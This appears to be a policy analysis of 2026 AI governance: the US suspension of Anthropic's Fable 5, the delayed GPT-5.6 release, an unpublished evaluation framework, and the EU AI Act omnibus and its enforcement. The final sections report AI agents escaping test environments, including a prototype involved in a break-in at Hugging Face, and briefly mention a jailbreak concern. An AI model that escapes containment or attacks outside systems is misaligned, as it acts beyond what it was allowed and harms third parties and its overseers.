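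Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day the letter arrived. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique it had reviewed was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no company could release anything. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

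On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". According to National Law Review, Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions for the time being, although it too no longer needed an export licence.

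### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company had agreed in the hope of a broad release within weeks and "a repeatable process" for later models.

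CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration gave permission, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June, 13 days earlier.

The framework promised in the June order might have turned these improvised steps into a known procedure. Officials finalised it in early August but did not publish it. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records after a request and a lawsuit. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) judged that the framework was still only "very partly" known. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether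 it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

The public also lost some of the information it used to get from testing. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already made it take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was public by July, so the halt either wasn't complete or didn't last.

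### Competing explanations

Conner makes the fullest case that the new arrangement is effectively a licensing system, and people with very different politics share this view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argues that the order established involuntary preapproval from the start. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

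The description fits what happened better than it fits the law. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and the letter to Anthropic formally concerned only foreigners. Yet in both cases the public got the model only after officials agreed, and a developer that had seen Anthropic lose its best product in 90 minutes would have reason to fear refusing a request. Two cases don't prove that every developer now needs permission, and outsiders can't check because the framework is unpublished.

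One explanation is that the government's action was a justified security response. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that it would now do the same for other models of that calibre. Another official, quoted by Transformer, wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The short duration fits this explanation. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The explanation would be more convincing if the government had published its evidence. The only detailed account of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down.

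The Trump administration retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to relax its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge blocked parts of these measures in March. In April officials also pushed out CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job.

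OpenAI had no such quarrel with the government and still had to hold back its model, which suggests retaliation wasn't the only motive. But the government asked OpenAI to hold back before launch, whereas it gave Anthropic a legal order afterwards. Anonymous sources disagree about why. An official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, which would mean the harsher treatment followed a refusal. A person close to the company told Dawn that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. If so, the government reversed its own decision within days, and the feud becomes a more plausible explanation.

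**Regulation by other means.** Alondra Nelson, the former Biden science official, offered a broader explanation five months before these events. Her essay in the journal Science, *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026), describes the administration's policy as one of the most interventionist approaches to technology in a generation, presented in the language of deregulation. The policy's tools include government investment in private firms, immigration controls, research funding and the attempt to override state AI laws by executive order. All of them give officials more discretion and reduce public accountability. Nelson calls this "hyper-regulation" in the abstract.

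Nelson uses "regulation" loosely, since a government doesn't impose a legal duty on anyone by buying shares in a company. But the argument doesn't depend on the word. Someone who had read the essay in January would have been less surprised in June than someone who had read only the Action Plan. Nelson's account is also compatible with the other three, because it concerns the method of control and leaves the motive open. Officials could have had a good security reason to act and still have done so without published criteria.

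### Delay, uncertainty and a request for rules

The direct disruption was brief, as the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks. A single pause of that length, like a 30-day review, shortens the public lead over China by at most a month, so the episode probably did little harm to US competitiveness as measured by frontier models.

Adoption of American AI abroad is a bigger worry. RANE (2026), a political risk firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that an American power to cut off access would hurt both the AI companies and the economies that depended on them. The administration had spent the previous year promoting exports of American AI. A foreign bank that builds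 its systems on Fable 5 now has to plan for losing access in an evening, whereas it can download a Chinese model and keep it.

Nobody has measured how many customers switched. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. But their popularity had been growing for 18 months, partly because they are cheap, so the June events can explain little of that figure.

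The clearest reaction came from the industry. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that technology companies had bet heavily on the administration's hands-off approach, and that some in the industry now yearned for Biden-style regulation. Anthropic already favoured a statutory process, so its request is weak evidence of a change of heart. The unnamed executives are better evidence, because they had wanted fewer rules and then saw what could replace them. They also stand to gain from regulation, since a published rule protects a company from being singled out and a large developer can easily afford to follow one. David Sacks, who still advises the White House, remained worried that overzealous testing by any agency would hold back innovation.

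### How much one case can show

The United States has had one administration in this period, and its interventions against particular models began only in June 2026. We can't observe what would have happened if Biden's order had stayed in place. Models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have put pressure on any government, and a different president might have sent the same letter. Developers were also already subject to an AI-specific state law, California's SB 53.

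The repeal itself also had little effect. If the Biden order had survived, Commerce would have received Anthropic's test results for Fable 5, but the government had reportedly tested the model anyway. The government lacked an agreed standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The Biden order didn't contain one, so keeping it would probably not have prevented the confusion in June.

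Removing AI-specific rules does not guarantee that a government will leave AI companies alone, because it can still use older powers, such as export controls. One counterexample is enough to establish this, without a comparison group. Showing that the lack of rules *caused* the government to improvise would require seeing how the same government behaved with a frontier AI law in place.

### A published rule or a decision for each case

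The June events also allow a comparison between two ways of controlling a release.

| | Published rule | Case-by-case discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A developer can read the criteria before it trains or launches a model | A developer learns the criteria, if at all, when an official contacts it |
| Speed | Months or years to write, then fixed deadlines | Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's launch |
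| Appeal | A company can challenge both the rule and a decision under it | A company may not know what evidence to contest |
| Favouritism | Possible in the drafting, but anyone can read the result | Hard to detect, because outsiders can't compare cases |

Predictability can matter more than the average delay. Suppose a published rule makes every model wait 30 days. A developer can submit its model a month early, prepare its marketing during the wait, and launch on the date it promised. If officials instead use their discretion to switch off one model in ten for 60 days after it launches, the average interruption is only six days. But a hospital that relies on one of those models loses it for two months. Customers can't tell which models will be switched off, so the careful ones all pay for a backup. If 1,000 customers each spend $100,000 a year on backups, the uncertainty costs $100 million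 a year, even if officials never switch off a model.

Discretion is better than a rule in an emergency. If a jailbreak really let anyone use a model to break into power stations, a government could not spend a year consulting on a rule. OpenAI's 13-day wait suggests that a vague rule administered slowly could also be worse than a quick private conversation.

The hardest problem with the route Commerce chose is that companies have limited ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that federal agencies ordinarily face, though a company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the law. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may not want to sue anyway.

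The Center for American Progress imagines two cases of favouritism. In one, a president names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other's. In the second, he holds back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but as long as the framework stays secret, there would be none even if it had.

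A legislature could combine approaches from the table by publishing criteria for ordinary releases and keeping a short emergency power for surprises, with written reasons, an expiry date and access to a court. Conner recommends something similar, and the FRONTIER Act's suspension power is a partial example. Under that bill, Lutnick could have suspended Fable 5 only if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is accurate, he would have struggled to make that finding. If he had better evidence than Anthropic knew about, he would have had a reason to present it.

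## Simplifying an AI law already in force: the European Union

By the summer of 2026, some American companies were asking for a published law on AI, which the European Union already had. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. European governments then began to worry that the law was holding their economies back, and in July 2026 the EU delayed and softened parts of it before they had taken effect.

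### What the AI Act covers

One part of the Act is use-based. It sorts AI systems into tiers by what people do with them.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit; AI safety parts in medical devices | Use representative data, manage risks, and show accuracy and cybersecurity before sale |
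| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none |

The other part of the Act regulates models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

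Both sets of duties can apply to one product. If a French software company builds a credit-scoring system on an American chatbot model, the American developer must meet the duties for models and the French company must meet those for high-risk systems.

*Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the Act as regulating concrete uses rather than the technology. That description fits the Act's risk tiers but not its duties on models, which apply however customers use the models. The rules in the tiers are also specific to AI.

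### Draghi's diagnosis

Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness came out in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force. It called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year and blamed a fragmented market that makes it hard for companies to raise money and grow. Regulation was one of several causes it identified. Draghi criticised Europe's habit of restricting companies before harm appears, and put the yearly cost of complying with GDPR at up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized firm and €10 million for a large one.

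Some of the fragmentation comes from regulation, because national authorities enforce GDPR differently. More uniform enforcement would remedy that without weakening the rules.

A year later Draghi put more emphasis on the rules themselves. He called for a "radical simplification" of GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones.

### What the Commission proposed and what became law

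The Commission had promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus package, which would amend many digital laws. One half dealt with GDPR, other data rules and cybersecurity, and the other half with the AI Act. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses €5 billion and public bodies €1 billion by 2029, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critical analysis from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

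| AI Act duty | Proposal of November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, due on 2 August 2026 | Start six months after the Commission confirms that standards or guidance are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, due on 2 August 2027 | Start 12 months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
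| Companies must ensure that their staff understand AI | Drop the duty and have governments encourage training | Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding |
| A company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it | Drop the duty | Keep the duty, with a simpler form |

*Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains the proposal to tie the rules' start dates to standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when to be ready, but the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

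Parliament approved the AI half on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The data half moved more slowly, and negotiations on it had not started by late March.

The new law also adds two bans, one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and one on those that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the date both bans took effect. Legislators moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery into the existing law on machine safety.

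The EU postponed rules that would bind a large number of ordinary businesses, but kept to its timetable for the safety duties of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. A government that thought frontier rules were the main threat to its competitiveness would do the opposite.

### Removing waste and shifting costs

*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), by the economist Mario Mariniello for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, offers a way to judge such changes. It treats regulation as producing two things people value. One is productivity, which stands for competitiveness. The other is "digital fairness", which covers privacy, safety, consumer protection and similar goods. A change has an efficiency effect if the two together increase and a distributive effect if either one falls, so it can have both.

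An estimate that counts only savings to business would show €100,000 in each of three hypothetical cases. In the first, the government abolishes a report that costs a company €100,000 a year and gives one regulator the same information the company already sends another. This harms nobody. In the second, the government abolishes a bias test that costs the company €100,000 and prevents €40,000 of losses to job applicants. Society is €60,000 better off, but the applicants are €40,000 worse off. In the third, the same test had prevented €150,000 of losses, so abolishing it leaves society €50,000 worse off.

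Mariniello applies the same reasoning to Draghi's 20% figure. GDPR requires companies to process only the data they need, so it raises the cost of data by design. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the cost is waste. If Europeans value privacy more than Americans do, as some surveys suggest, part of the economic gap with the United States reflects a choice, and better drafting of the law won't remove that part.

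The Commission has also made the opposite mistake. Mariniello found that none of the impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019 mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

The framework is more useful for identifying who loses from a change than for deciding whether the change is worthwhile, because productivity and fairness can't be added together without a common unit.

### Two changes put to the test

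A company might sell software that only checks whether job applications are complete, and conclude that this task is too minor to count as high-risk. The original Act still requires the company to register the software in a public EU database. The Commission estimated that dropping this registration duty would save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies 1,485 companies.

That total might pay for two inspectors. Without the register, national authorities would have to find these systems themselves before checking whether the companies had judged correctly, and two extra inspectors could do little of that work across 27 countries. The proposal would mostly have moved a small cost from companies to authorities and the public. The final law comes closer to removing waste, because companies submit less information but outsiders can still see which systems claim the exemption.

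Delaying the high-risk rules for hiring software by 16 months more plausibly removes waste, because standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that explain how to comply. Without the delay, a vendor that had to prove in August 2026 that its data were representative would have paid consultants to guess what that meant, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

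But the delay also shifts burdens onto rejected applicants and companies that prepared for the original date. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law, but they have to wait longer, some much longer than 16 months, for duties that would make vendors test and document their systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a vendor that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 and put off improvements. Companies that prepared for the original date have already spent money that slower competitors could save.

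The delay is easier to justify than dropping registration, but it affects far more people, and the Commission did not estimate how much it would harm them.

### The case for the omnibus

Supporters argue that the delay fixes a failure of preparation without weakening the law's aims. Standards were missing, and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found both problems and called for simplification that would keep the law's protective purpose intact. Parliament says in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* that the postponement prevents legal uncertainty. Many in industry wanted an even longer postponement.

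The Commission also had some evidence of what businesses found difficult. It held a public consultation, asked for written evidence, consulted a panel of small firms and ran a "reality check" in which companies described their experience. Even Bruegel's *The European Commission’s Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025), which Mariniello wrote just before the proposal came out, calls some of the expected changes common sense. These included a single place to report data breaches and cyberattacks, and simpler documentation for smaller companies.

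### The missing impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU proposal. It justified this by saying the changes were targeted and technical. That justification is reasonable for changes to paperwork but weak for postponing protections that legislators had negotiated for years.

Instead of an assessment, the Commission published a working document that estimated savings. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment of indirect costs and benefits alongside such figures. The largest AI figure the Centre discusses is a saving of €222.75 million a year from ending the duty to train staff, 1,500 times the saving from registration. The estimate leaves out what governments would spend on encouraging training instead. Companies will probably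 save less than this because the final law keeps a weaker version of the duty.

The centre warns that the EU's Court of Justice could find some changes disproportionate if legislators lacked the information to judge their effects. The EU's Ombudsman had preliminarily found maladministration in the preparation of an earlier omnibus on sustainability rules. These are good reasons to distrust the savings figures, but they don't show that the changes are harmful.

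### Who gains

Bruegel also objects that large American firms may benefit most. Competitiveness is relative, so if looser rules help American companies more than their European rivals, Europe falls further behind. This is plausible for the data half of the package, because a company with 100 million European users gains more from freer use of personal data than a start-up with 10,000.

This argument is less convincing for the AI law that legislators adopted. That law extends several concessions to small and medium-sized companies and to slightly larger "small mid-caps", which large technology companies can't use. The delay helps any company that sells high-risk systems, wherever it is based. Nobody has yet measured how much each group of companies gains.

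Even the full €5 billion would be less than 1% of the extra investment Draghi wanted in a single year. In 2024 European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion, compared with $80.8 billion for American ones. According to Bruegel, companies name uncertainty, skills shortages, access to finance and national fragmentation as bigger barriers to investment than regulation. This fits Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag.

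### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains. The office can also demand information and access to models.

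The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million, while California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. The European Commission's AI Office is small for the task. Earlier in 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

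The first requests for information went out by early October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on security and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe has the same duties as an American one, so enforcing the Act need not help China in the AI race.

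OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's break-outs from test environments before announcing them publicly, and voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office received the companies' replies to its formal questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

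On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported the same position on 6 December. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. A formal case could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

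### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The Act may not apply to the break-outs at all, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, though it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. This can be read in at least three ways.

Some lawyers think the exemption covers a laboratory test even if it goes wrong. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so this reading fits the wording well in its case. It fits less well if any of the other models involved was already on sale, because a test of that model would not have come before its release.

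A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened at Hugging Face. Under this approach, a developer would not know whether the Act covered a test until the test had failed. The Commission could punish an escape, but it would struggle to require better containment beforehand.

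Bloomberg's sources suggest a third approach, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. If a company already sells such a model, the Commission could argue that careless testing breaches this duty. This argument would let the Commission intervene earlier, but it is harder to apply to a separate prototype that the company has never sold.

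Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers it unresolved whether the Act covers models that a company uses internally, for example to write code or design its next model. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, which could include those it uses itself. But Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A developer could argue that designing a new model fits this exemption, and the Commission could reply that the purpose is commercial. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

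If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice may have to choose between these readings. Legislators could also rewrite the exemption, but they missed the chance to do so in the omnibus, which they signed on 8 July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began the next day, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.
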